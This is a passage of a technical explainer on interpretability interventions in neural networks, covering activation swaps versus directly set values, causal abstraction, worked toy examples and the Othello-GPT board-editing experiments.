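# Setting a concept inside a neural network to values that no input produces

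## Two ways to change what a network represents

Interpretability researchers study what a neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output. In an intervention, one of their main tools, they pause the network partway through a computation, overwrite some of its internal numbers, and let the computation finish to see how the output changes. They can copy the new numbers from the same network's run on a different input, or choose the numbers themselves. Choosing them lets researchers test values that no input produces, such as a day of the week halfway between Monday and Tuesday, or a cheerfulness ten times stronger than any real sentence produces. The network computes an output from whatever numbers it gets, so the experiment always returns a result, but it is harder to tell whether that result means anything.

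### Activations and concepts

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The model starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a stack of layers updates these vectors one layer at a time. In a transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, each layer makes two updates. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes both updates as additions to a running sum. Later layers take that sum as their input, so an edit at one layer can affect everything after it.

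An activation is the vector at a given layer and position. In BERT-base, a small and much-studied language model from 2018, each activation has 768 numbers. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space, just as two numbers can locate a point on a map.

Researchers look for human concepts in how these points are laid out. In the simplest case, a concept corresponds to a direction. If w is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the dot product w·h measures how far the activation h lies along it. The dot product is computed by multiplying w and h number by number and adding up the results. If w is a direction for sentiment, cheerful sentences score high and gloomy ones score low. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts take this form. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which every concept has a direction, from a weak version,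 on which only some do, and find substantial evidence against the strong one. A direction need not line up with any single neuron. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions that involve many neurons.

Other concepts need more than one number. Their values can trace a curve inside a subspace, such as a plane, spanned by several perpendicular directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. They located the circle in Mistral by fitting a map from activations to a plane, with day number α at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). A circle places every day between the day before it and the day after it, whereas a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days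 farthest apart even though Monday follows Sunday. Such curves and surfaces are called activation manifolds.

### Why researchers edit activations as well as reading them

The usual way to find a concept is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept's value from the activations alone. If a probe on layer 6 can tell past tense from present tense, then the layer-6 activations carry that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) pointed out that early work had largely taken for granted that the network itself uses the information. But the probe is trained separately from the network, and it can pick up a pattern that no later layer depends on.

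Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this on a task for which the correct method is known in advance. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, but deleting the depth direction from the activations did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its matching opener, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. The network probably did use the depth information, since further edits inside the attention computation suggested that the same directions help determine where attention goes.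 A conclusion that a network does not use some information therefore depends on which edit the researcher tried.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, reports that middle-layer vectors for image patches containing objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors for the same patches, but it had no influence on the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

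### Copying a value from another input

The Stanford AI Lab explains the first kind of intervention with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network begins by adding the first two inputs and stores the subtotal in a particular hidden unit. If so, that unit should hold 4 on the input [1, 3, 5], where the output is 9, and 9 on [4, 5, 6], where the output is 15. To test this, a researcher runs the network on [1, 3, 5] again but replaces the unit's value with its value from the run on [4, 5, 6]. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 9 + 5 = 14.

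Here [1, 3, 5] is the base input, whose run the researcher edits, and [4, 5, 6] is the source input, which supplies the new value. This is an input-swapping intervention, or swap for short. Researchers call it an interchange intervention or activation patching. Causal abstraction is the formal theory for comparing a network with a simple algorithm in this way.

A concept seldom has a hidden unit to itself, so most swaps have to work on directions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search for this. Stack the concept's k directions, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another, as the rows of a matrix R. Then Rh is a list of k numbers, the concept's coordinates in the activation h. With a base activation h_b and a source activation h_s, the edited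 activation is

h′ = h_b + Rᵀ(Rh_s − Rh_b)

The bracketed term is the difference between the source's coordinates and the base's. Multiplying by Rᵀ turns those k differences back into a full-length vector. Adding that vector to h_b replaces the concept's coordinates and leaves everything perpendicular to the concept's directions unchanged. This is equivalent to rotating the axes until the first k line up with the concept, overwriting those k numbers, and rotating back. Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights frozen and adjusts R by gradient descent until swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesised algorithm would give.

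Geiger and colleagues illustrate all this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its hidden activation has two numbers,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means true. Both hidden numbers mix the two inputs, but the direction w = (0.94, 0.34) recovers the first input exactly.

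| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activation (h₁, h₂) | w·h | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | 1 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1 | 0.08 | true |

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing the first input from false to true should make the answer true. Copying the value of neuron h₁ from the source changes the activation to (0.60, 0.94) and the output to −0.26, which is still false. Swapping the coordinate along w works. That coordinate is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, so the swap adds w to the activation, giving (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which is true. The network does represent the first input, but copying h₁ failed because it used the wrong axes.

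A swap can write only 0 or 1 along w, whatever the base and source, because no input gives any other coordinate. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the general point that a swap can use only values that the network reaches on actual inputs.

### Choosing the value directly

A value-setting intervention drops the source input. The researcher picks a target number c and computes

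h′ = h + (c − w·h)w

The term in brackets is the gap between the target and the current coordinate, and the edit moves the activation along w by that amount. Taking the dot product of both sides with w shows that the new coordinate is exactly c, since w·w = 1. Coordinates perpendicular to w do not change, and the edit is the shortest move that reaches c. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) frames concept erasure as finding the nearest vector with a chosen list of concept scores. For a single direction of length 1, the result is the formula above.

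The directions for several concepts may not be perpendicular, in which case editing one concept also changes the others. For example, if a second unit direction v has w·v = 0.3, raising the first coordinate by 2 raises the second by 0.6. The erasure method avoids this by setting all the scores at once. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) gives each concept a separate coordinate, changes the chosen ones, and adds back the rest of the activation unchanged.

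Setting a value also differs from linear steering, which adds a fixed multiple of a vector to every activation. Adding w to the four activations in the table changes a coordinate from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2, whereas setting c = 1 makes the coordinate 1 in all four.

Setting c = 1 in the base activation (−0.34, 0.94) gives (0.60, 1.28), the same point as the swap, but c can take any value. At c = 0.5 the activation is (0.13, 1.11) and the output is −0.56, so the answer is false. At c = 3 the activation is (2.48, 1.97) and the output is 2.64, so the answer is true, with a much larger output than any real input produces. The answer flips from false to true at about c = 0.94.

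The flip point depends on the constant 1.8 in the output formula, so it would be a mistake to report that this network counts an input as true once it is 94% true. A constant of 1.5 would also give the right answer on all four inputs, but the flip would come at about c = 0.70. The two networks give the same answer on every input they could receive but opposite answers at c = 0.8, where the task defines no right answer.

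Value setting can also be more conservative. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), an early example, splits a word's activation into a part that encodes relative clauses and a remainder, then sets the feature to either value regardless of what the original activation encoded. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) sets the coordinate to its average among samples with or without the concept, or to a high or low quantile of the observed coordinates. *ReFT* (2024), a method for adapting language models, keeps the subspace from the swap formula but sets the values in it with a learned formula applied to the base activation.

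Engels and colleagues made both kinds of change in their weekday experiments. They first moved activations to the ideal point for another weekday, which they calculated from the day's label rather than from a source activation. They also replaced the rest of the activation with its average across prompts, in case it held a second copy of the day, so this edit changed more than the formula above does. They then swept a grid of 21 radii and 100 angles across the plane, where nearly all the points correspond to no weekday.

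In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that setting a feature to the same constant can have very different effects in different contexts. So for several of the methods they compared, they instead set the chosen feature to a multiple of the largest feature in the same activation. They acknowledge that the edited activations may not resemble ones the model normally produces, but expect such edits to be reasonable in practice.

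### Where real activations lie

To make that worry precise, we have to define "normally". Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, treat the part of a model that produces activations as a function from texts to points. Any distribution over texts then gives a distribution over points, in which common texts contribute more often than rare ones. When nothing is edited, this is the natural distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, observe that researchers who run intervention experiments assume the edited activations are realistic for the network, often without testing this.

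The occupied region is the part of activation space that natural activations fall in or near, and the empty region is the rest. The boundary depends on what distance the researcher counts as near and on which inputs are allowed. The AND network has just four natural activations, but allowing 0.5 as an input would add more. A language model's inputs are harder to extend this way, because its vocabulary has no token halfway between Monday and Tuesday. Context might still push the activation for "Monday" towards Tuesday, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines 49,678 natural excerpts ending in a weekday to find out whether the apparent movement between days is real.

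Most of the activation space in any large network is empty. Dividing each of BERT's 768 axes in half splits the space into 2⁷⁶⁸ cells, roughly a 1 followed by 231 zeros. Any collection of text could produce activations in only a tiny fraction of them. A freely chosen edit can therefore easily create an activation that no input has ever produced.

It can do so in four ways, and the AND network is enough to show them:

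1. The value can be an unseen combination of seen values. Suppose the network only ever receives the first three inputs in the table. Copying x₁ = 1 from (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces the activation (0.60, 1.28), which none of the three inputs gives, although each coordinate on its own is familiar. Swaps can run into this as well as settings.
2. It can lie between seen values, like c = 0.5.
3. It can lie beyond them, like c = 3.
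4. It can lie along a direction that no input uses. Give the activation a third number that is 0 on every input, then write 5 into it. If the output formula has a weight on that number, the output will move, and no amount of ordinary testing would have revealed the connection.

These four cases organise what follows.

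## What a swap can show and what a set value can show

Swaps can test the claim that a network solves a task on its ordinary inputs by following a certain algorithm, because they copy values from runs on those inputs. To test whether the network would follow the same algorithm at values no input produces, a researcher has to set the values directly. A researcher can also set values just to change what the network does, without claiming anything about algorithms. Causal abstraction, the formal theory behind swaps, defines the difference between the two claims precisely.

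### Matching a network to an algorithm

The theory treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from others. The network's variables are the numbers it computes, while the algorithm's are intermediate results such as a subtotal. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

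Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, relate the two models with two maps. One map, τ, translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Write N_i for the network N under intervention i, and A_ω(i) for the algorithm A under the translated intervention. The algorithm matches the network if

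τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(A_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, the researcher edits the network, lets it finish and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the edit and then runs the algorithm. Both routes must give the same answer. In the earlier network that adds three numbers, writing 9 into the subtotal unit translates to "let the subtotal be 9", and both routes give 14.

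The condition applies only to interventions that ω covers, and ω can leave some out. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) therefore has researchers state an "abstraction context", the set of interventions and environments over which they evaluate the match.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation does not specify where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Constructive abstraction does so by giving each variable its own non-overlapping block of network variables and a labelling rule that determines the variable's value from its block. Single neurons seldom make good blocks in a trained network, so Geiger, Harding and Icard allow a change of coordinates before the blocks are chosen, such as the rotation that distributed alignment search looks for.

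The interventions must also be independent controls. Setting two variables must give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice must leave only the later value. The value-setting formula meets the second requirement, since setting a coordinate to 1 and then to 3 leaves it at 3. Linear steering does not, because adding a vector twice moves the activation twice as far.

Settings along two directions pass the first test only if the directions are perpendicular. For example, if two unit directions have w·v = 0.3 and an activation's coordinate along each is 0, setting the w coordinate to 1 and then the v coordinate to 1 leaves w at 1.21 and v at 1. In the opposite order, w ends at 1 and v at 1.21. Neither order sets both concepts to 1, so neither corresponds to setting both variables in the algorithm.

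### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a small network built by hand. It takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. It outputs yes if x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false, and no otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks each equality, then outputs yes if the two results match.

The network has no single unit for either check. For the first pair it computes two hidden units,

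h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and it computes h₃ and h₄ from the second pair in the same way. Let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄. The remaining layers compute

Y = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b),

and the answer is yes if Y is at most 0. The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but with that sign the network would answer no when both pairs are unequal. A larger version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* has the minus sign. The printed network also replaces a negative Y with 0, which changes no answer.

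| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | yes |

The first check corresponds to the block containing h₁ and h₂. The paper's labelling rule, called the match rule here, counts the pair as equal if h₁ = h₂, and does the same for h₃ and h₄. Copying a block from another input's run can write only (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so every swap leads to a row of the table and the network agrees with the algorithm. For the larger version, which has three shapes in place of 0 and 1, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code that verifies this agreement for 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations with two.

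A constructive abstraction must cover every swap. Each input to the algorithm has a counterpart in the network, so the labelling rules must be defined for every state that the network reaches on those inputs, which are the states that swaps copy. The argument extends to recursive swaps, which copy a value from a run that already contains a swap. Recursive swaps can therefore copy some values that no unedited run produces.

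To label a hidden state, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues find an input that produces it, run the algorithm on the matching input, and use the variable's value as the label. If no input produces the state, they leave its label undefined. If two inputs produce the same state but give the variable different values, the proposed match between the network and the algorithm fails.

### Writing states that no input produces

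The units h₁ and h₂ can never both be positive, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have opposite signs. A researcher can still set them to (1, 1), which the match rule treats as an equal pair. If the second pair's units are (0, 0), both pairs count as equal and the algorithm outputs yes. But a is now 2 and b is 0, so Y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network outputs no.

The mismatch disappears under a different labelling rule, the zero rule, which labels a pair equal only if both units are 0. The two rules give the same labels for every state that an input can produce, so no swap could give evidence for one over the other. On the edited state, the zero rule labels the first pair unequal and the second equal, so the algorithm outputs no, as the network does.

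Larger values cause trouble for both rules:

| Written to h₁, h₂ | Written to h₃, h₄ | Y | Network | Algorithm, match rule | Algorithm, zero rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.02 | no | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | (10, 0) | −1.89 | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) | (200, 0) | 0.01 | no | yes | yes |

When a and b are both positive, the network answers yes as long as the larger is at most 199 times the smaller. The algorithm has no such limit, because it counts a pair as unequal no matter how large or small the difference is.

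No other rule can fix this unless it leaves some states unlabelled. Suppose a researcher sets one unit of each pair to 1, 100 or 10,000 and the other to 0, where a and b are the nonzero values in the two pairs. The network answers yes for a = 1 with b = 1, for a = 1 with b = 100, and for a = 10,000 with b = 100. The algorithm answers yes only when the two pairs have the same label, so matching the network in these cases would require giving all of these states the same label. But then the algorithm would also answer yes for a = 10,000 with b = 1, where the network answers no.

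Whether this refutes the proposed algorithm depends on what counts as implementing it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow labelling rules to leave some states unlabelled, but they note that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's 2019 definition requires a label for every state. Under the 2019 definition, this network does not implement the algorithm with these blocks.

Some systems do meet the stricter standard. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives the example of a petition on which 99 people vote after seeing advertisements. The simplified model divides the voters into three groups of 33, keeps only the number of yes votes in each, and accepts the petition if the total exceeds 49. A researcher could force any pattern of votes on a group, including one that no advertisement would produce, and the simplified model would still predict the result, because every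 pattern has a count of yes votes and affects the result only through that count. Training a neural network on ordinary inputs puts no comparable constraint on states the network never enters.

### What swaps leave untested

An input can also cause the wrong answer at b = 200. Given (1, 0, 200, 0), the network would compute a = 1 and b = 200 and answer no, although both pairs are unequal. A researcher who has only inputs of 0 and 1 could find this weakness by setting hidden values, but not by swapping them. No input can cause the wrong answer at (1, 1), because no choice of x₁ and x₂, however large, makes both units positive. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to look at how the earlier layer computes the units.

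A researcher can therefore set values in place of inputs they do not have. Lorenz and Tull formalize this advantage. They define interchange abstraction, a weaker notion than constructive abstraction, which checks the same condition only on states that the network produces. They introduce it because researchers may be unable to check arbitrary states in practice. Setting values can test constructive abstraction, but the researcher needs a label for each value.

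Restricting the tests to states that occur can also hide which variable matters. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An abstraction that attributes the output to the irrelevant input meets the formal definition on the inputs considered, but it gives wrong predictions once the inputs can differ. A commenter suggests adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. A reply objects that this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism. Changing one input while holding the other fixed would show which one affects the output, but it would put the model in a state outside the ones considered.

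The usual score for a swap experiment is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts, defines causal abstraction itself relative to a dataset of input pairs. The more general score in *Causal Abstraction* depends on how the researcher measures agreement, how often each intervention occurs in the test, and whether the results are averaged or summarized another way.

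An algorithm's score can depend on which interventions the test uses. On the equality network, the algorithm scores 100% if the test contains only swaps. If half the trials are swaps and the other half set the first pair to (1, 1) and the second to (0, 0), it scores 50% under the match rule. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the interventions used.

Researchers can keep set values close to what swaps would write by comparing the sizes of the edits. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses an edit whose scale researchers can compare with the displacements that swaps produce. In the equality network, this comparison would flag the value 200, since a swap changes a hidden unit by at most 1. It would not flag (1, 1), because moving a pair's units from (0, 0) to (1, 1) covers a distance of √2, the same as a swap that takes them from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

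Swap results can also be misread, even when every copied value is one that real inputs produce. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by swapping one component also includes interactions with other components. Suppose the output is the product of two components, p and q. Replacing p = 1 with p = 3 raises the output by 2 when q is 1, but by 10 when q is 5. Because the measured effect depends on q as well as p, a researcher who wants to attribute behaviour to one component should repeat the swap across different base inputs.

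### Controlling a network without explaining it

A successful swap experiment gives a researcher some control over the network, because choosing the source input determines the answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that having control over a network does not imply that a swap would succeed. Steering can move activations off the natural distribution, and it can act on a hidden vector that has the same value on every input. Swapping that vector has no effect, because it replaces the value with itself.

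The version of the AND network with an unused third number shows how this could happen. If that number has a weight of 1 in the output formula, writing 5 into it raises the output from −1.80 to 3.20 on the input (0, 0), and it makes the answer true on the other inputs as well. The researcher now has a reliable way to force the answer, but has learned nothing about how the network computes AND, since the third number contributes nothing on any input. (A later section takes up the dispute over whether swaps within a subspace can also work through normally silent directions.)

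The theory can still describe steering if the researcher defines ω on steering edits instead of swaps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that an analysis without swaps "will fail to uncover how the network reasons", though it may uncover how to control that reasoning. Their claim makes swaps necessary for an explanation but doesn't rule out set values as a further test. The limit of 199 in the equality network is a real property of its computation that no swap between inputs of 0 and 1 could reveal.

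What researchers can learn by setting a value also depends on the algorithm they are testing. Ablation, a common special case, overwrites part of a network with zeros or an average value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues represent it with an algorithm that has a single switch, which is 0 when the network runs normally and 1 when the researcher has removed the concept. The algorithm has no variable for the concept's values. They conclude that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. By the same reasoning, showing that adding more of a vector produces more cheerful text supports the claim that the vector can be used to control cheerfulness. To support a claim about the network's algorithm, the researcher would need to set the concept to several values and predict a particular result for each.

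### When labels can fit anything

The equality network agreed with its algorithm more often after a change of labelling rule, which raises the question of how much freedom a researcher should have in choosing the rule. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the change of coordinates can be any reversible function, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The match covers both swaps and recursive swaps, so with this much freedom the test cannot show which algorithm a network uses.

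The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as text strings are, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. It also assumes that, at every layer, different inputs give different activations and each possible output can be produced by some activation. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to satisfying these conditions, but they acknowledge that at least one fails in some settings.

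Roughly, the proof uses the freedom to choose how to map combinations of coordinates that no input produces. Because each input has its own activation, the new coordinates can encode anything about the input, including every variable of the algorithm. A swap combines one coordinate from the source with the others from the base. If no input produces that combination, the map is free to choose which activation it translates back into. A sufficiently flexible map can choose one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the assumption about outputs guarantees that such an activation exists.

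Researchers can learn such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on a version of the equality task that uses vectors instead of single numbers. They searched for several algorithms inside it, using either linear maps or reversible neural networks. The accuracy of two algorithms that compute equality fell substantially by the third layer with linear maps, but was close to perfect in every layer with reversible neural networks. Even when the small network had random, untrained weights, the most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy.

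They found the same thing in language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task is to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, for the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to randomly initialised models of every size with up to 100% accuracy, although these models could not do the task. Since these models were untrained, the apparent algorithm must have come largely from the map.

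Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss concepts that the network encodes in some other way, but allowing any map makes it possible to find almost any algorithm in the network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy.

Their results also suggest that testing the learned map on new cases partly solves this problem. In the name task, the map failed on people's names that had not appeared in training. There is no reason to expect a map that has only memorised how to produce the right answers to work on new cases, so success on them is better evidence than a perfect score on the training cases.

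Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and draw a similar lesson. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements any computation if the standards are loose enough. In their view, even a contrived map identifies an implementation in a minimal sense, because a researcher could in principle use it to control the network. A good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour on untried inputs, and perhaps after further training. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks. In one, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, with the currency changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

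Linear maps are safer than unrestricted ones, but they can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task.

These findings matter for value setting because a state that no input produces has no predefined label. The researcher has to extend a rule fitted to natural activations, and that extension is a separate hypothesis. In the AND network, extending the direction w in a straight line labels c = 3 as "x₁ is 3", but the AND algorithm does not define an answer for that value. If researchers can choose the label after seeing the output, they can make almost any output fit. A fair test needs a simple labeling rule, fixed in advance, and settings that were not used to choose the rule.

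We can test the zero rule this way. It removed the mismatch in the case with (1, 1) and (0, 0), so that case no longer counts as evidence for it. For a new case, we write (1, 1) into the first pair and (1, 0) into the second. The match rule predicts no, and the zero rule predicts yes. The network computes Y = 1 − 2.97 = −1.97 and answers yes. This supports the zero rule for small values, although the rule still fails once b reaches 200.

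## Combining values that never occur together

Even if each value in an edited activation occurs for some input, there may be no input that produces all of them together. This can happen when swapping in values from another input as well as when setting them directly, because the copied part and the part left in place may never occur together.

### Two concepts that always agree

Suppose a network reads book reviews, and in its data every review of a science book is positive and every review of a novel is negative. Let the coordinate p be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and q be 1 for a science book and 0 for a novel. The natural activations are then (0, 0) and (1, 1). Copying p from a positive review into a negative one gives (1, 0), which represents a positive review of a novel, a combination the network has never processed.

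The network's response to the new combination depends on weights that its data did not constrain. The rules "output p", "output q", "output p times q" and "output the larger of p and q" agree on both natural activations, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but on (1, 0) they give 1, 0, 0 and 1. An output of 1 on (1, 0) therefore rules out "output q" and "output p times q", which no test on natural activations could do.

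It can also mislead. Grant and colleagues give the example of a layer that computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and answers according to the sign of y. On every input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base, where y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, where y = −1. Copying h₂ alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The answer has changed to the source's answer, so a researcher could easily conclude that h₂ carries the information behind it. Copying h₁ and h₂ together gives y = 1, which correctly suggests that the pair has no effect. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in practical models, although it could arise if a layer's inputs vary in only a few ways.

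In other cases an unfamiliar combination does no harm. Suppose variable A is always 2 when variable B is low and 5 when B is high, and the later layers use only A's sign. Copying the 2 into an activation where B is high creates a pair that no input produces, but the output stays the same because 2 and 5 are both positive. Grant and colleagues consider such a swap harmless if the researcher only wants to know which directions the network uses.

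### When swaps stay among natural activations

Swapping values between two natural activations can create a combination that no input produces. Grant and colleagues start with a two-dimensional case in which the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. The researcher takes the first coordinate from one point in the disc, the source, and the second from another, the base. If the disc is centred at the origin, the source is (r, 0) and the base is (0, r), then the edited activation is (r, r). This is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge of the disc.

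That is the worst case for a disc. If both points are drawn uniformly from the disc, the result falls outside it with probability ½ − 4/π², or about 9.5%. Edited points land outside the original set much more often when that set is a circle with nothing inside. The seven ideal weekday points from the earlier formula give 42 ordered pairs of different days. Copying only the first coordinate from one day to the other moves the edited point off the circle in 36 of those pairs. In the other six, the two days have the same first coordinate, so nothing changes. No such swap turns one weekday into another, but copying both coordinates does, so a researcher should swap the whole subspace that holds a concept.

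Grant and colleagues also prove a general result. Let I₁ be the set of values that the first coordinate takes on natural activations, I₂ the set for the second, and so on up to I_d. Swaps of any choice of coordinates always land on natural activations if, and only if, the natural activations are the full product

I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d,

which contains every combination of those values.

If every combination of familiar values occurs naturally, a swap can only produce another natural activation. To prove the converse, we suppose that swaps never leave the natural activations. We can build any combination of familiar values by starting from a natural activation with the right first coordinate, copying in the second coordinate from a natural activation that has it, then the third, and so on. Each step gives another natural activation, so the final combination must be natural too.

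If the set of natural activations is a product and is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Discs, balls and tilted boxes are convex but are not products. A product that isn't convex can have gaps, as with the four corners of a square, which have nothing between them.

Whether a swap can produce an activation that no input produces depends on the choice of axes. In the AND network, swapping a single neuron can do so, as when copying h₁ earlier gave (0.60, 0.94). But along w and the direction perpendicular to it, the coordinates are the two inputs. All four combinations of 0 and 1 occur, so swaps along these directions always give one of the four natural activations.

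Even well-chosen axes cannot supply combinations that the data lacks. With 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, every swap would be natural only if the data included all 1,048,576 combinations. No collection of text comes close to covering every combination of the concepts that a language model represents, so researchers should expect some swaps to produce new combinations. It is harder to tell whether the later layers handle these as they handle familiar ones.

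### Editing a board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known favourable case comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

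Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello. It has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of tile names such as E3 and D6, without the rules or a picture of the board. On games held out from training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any game that opened at C5 still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

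To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read each tile as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. The next step was to use these probes to change the board. In the best-performing version, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the network on an unfinished game as far as layer 4, and take the activation x at the last move.
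2. Choose a target board B′ that differs from the real one in a single tile. Adjust x in small steps, leaving the probe's weights fixed, so that the probe's reading moves towards B′. Each step is x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the step size and L measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and B′.
3. Put the edited activation back and run the next layer.
4. Edit that layer's output in the same way, and continue to layer 8, which supplies the predicted moves.

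Li and colleagues edited every layer from the fourth onwards because later layers also use the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the original game. In one example, an edit at the fifth layer changed the colour of the disc at C4, but one layer later the probe gave the original colour again. Further edits preserved the change. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe's output matched the new board but the predicted moves did not, because too little computation remained. A changed probe reading is therefore not enough to show that an edit has worked.

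The researchers tested the method on 1,000 target boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. The unreachable boards still have well-defined right answers, because whether a move is legal depends only on where the discs are and whose turn it is. The researchers therefore cannot choose the right answer after seeing the output.

If the target board has N legal moves, the score compares them with the network's N most probable moves. It counts each illegal move on the network's list and each legal move missing from it, so a single wrong choice counts as two errors. After the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Without the edits, it averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same target boards. The edited network averaged one wrong choice per 17 or so reachable boards and one per 33 or so unreachable boards. The two sets contain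 different cases, so the difference doesn't show that unreachable boards are easier.

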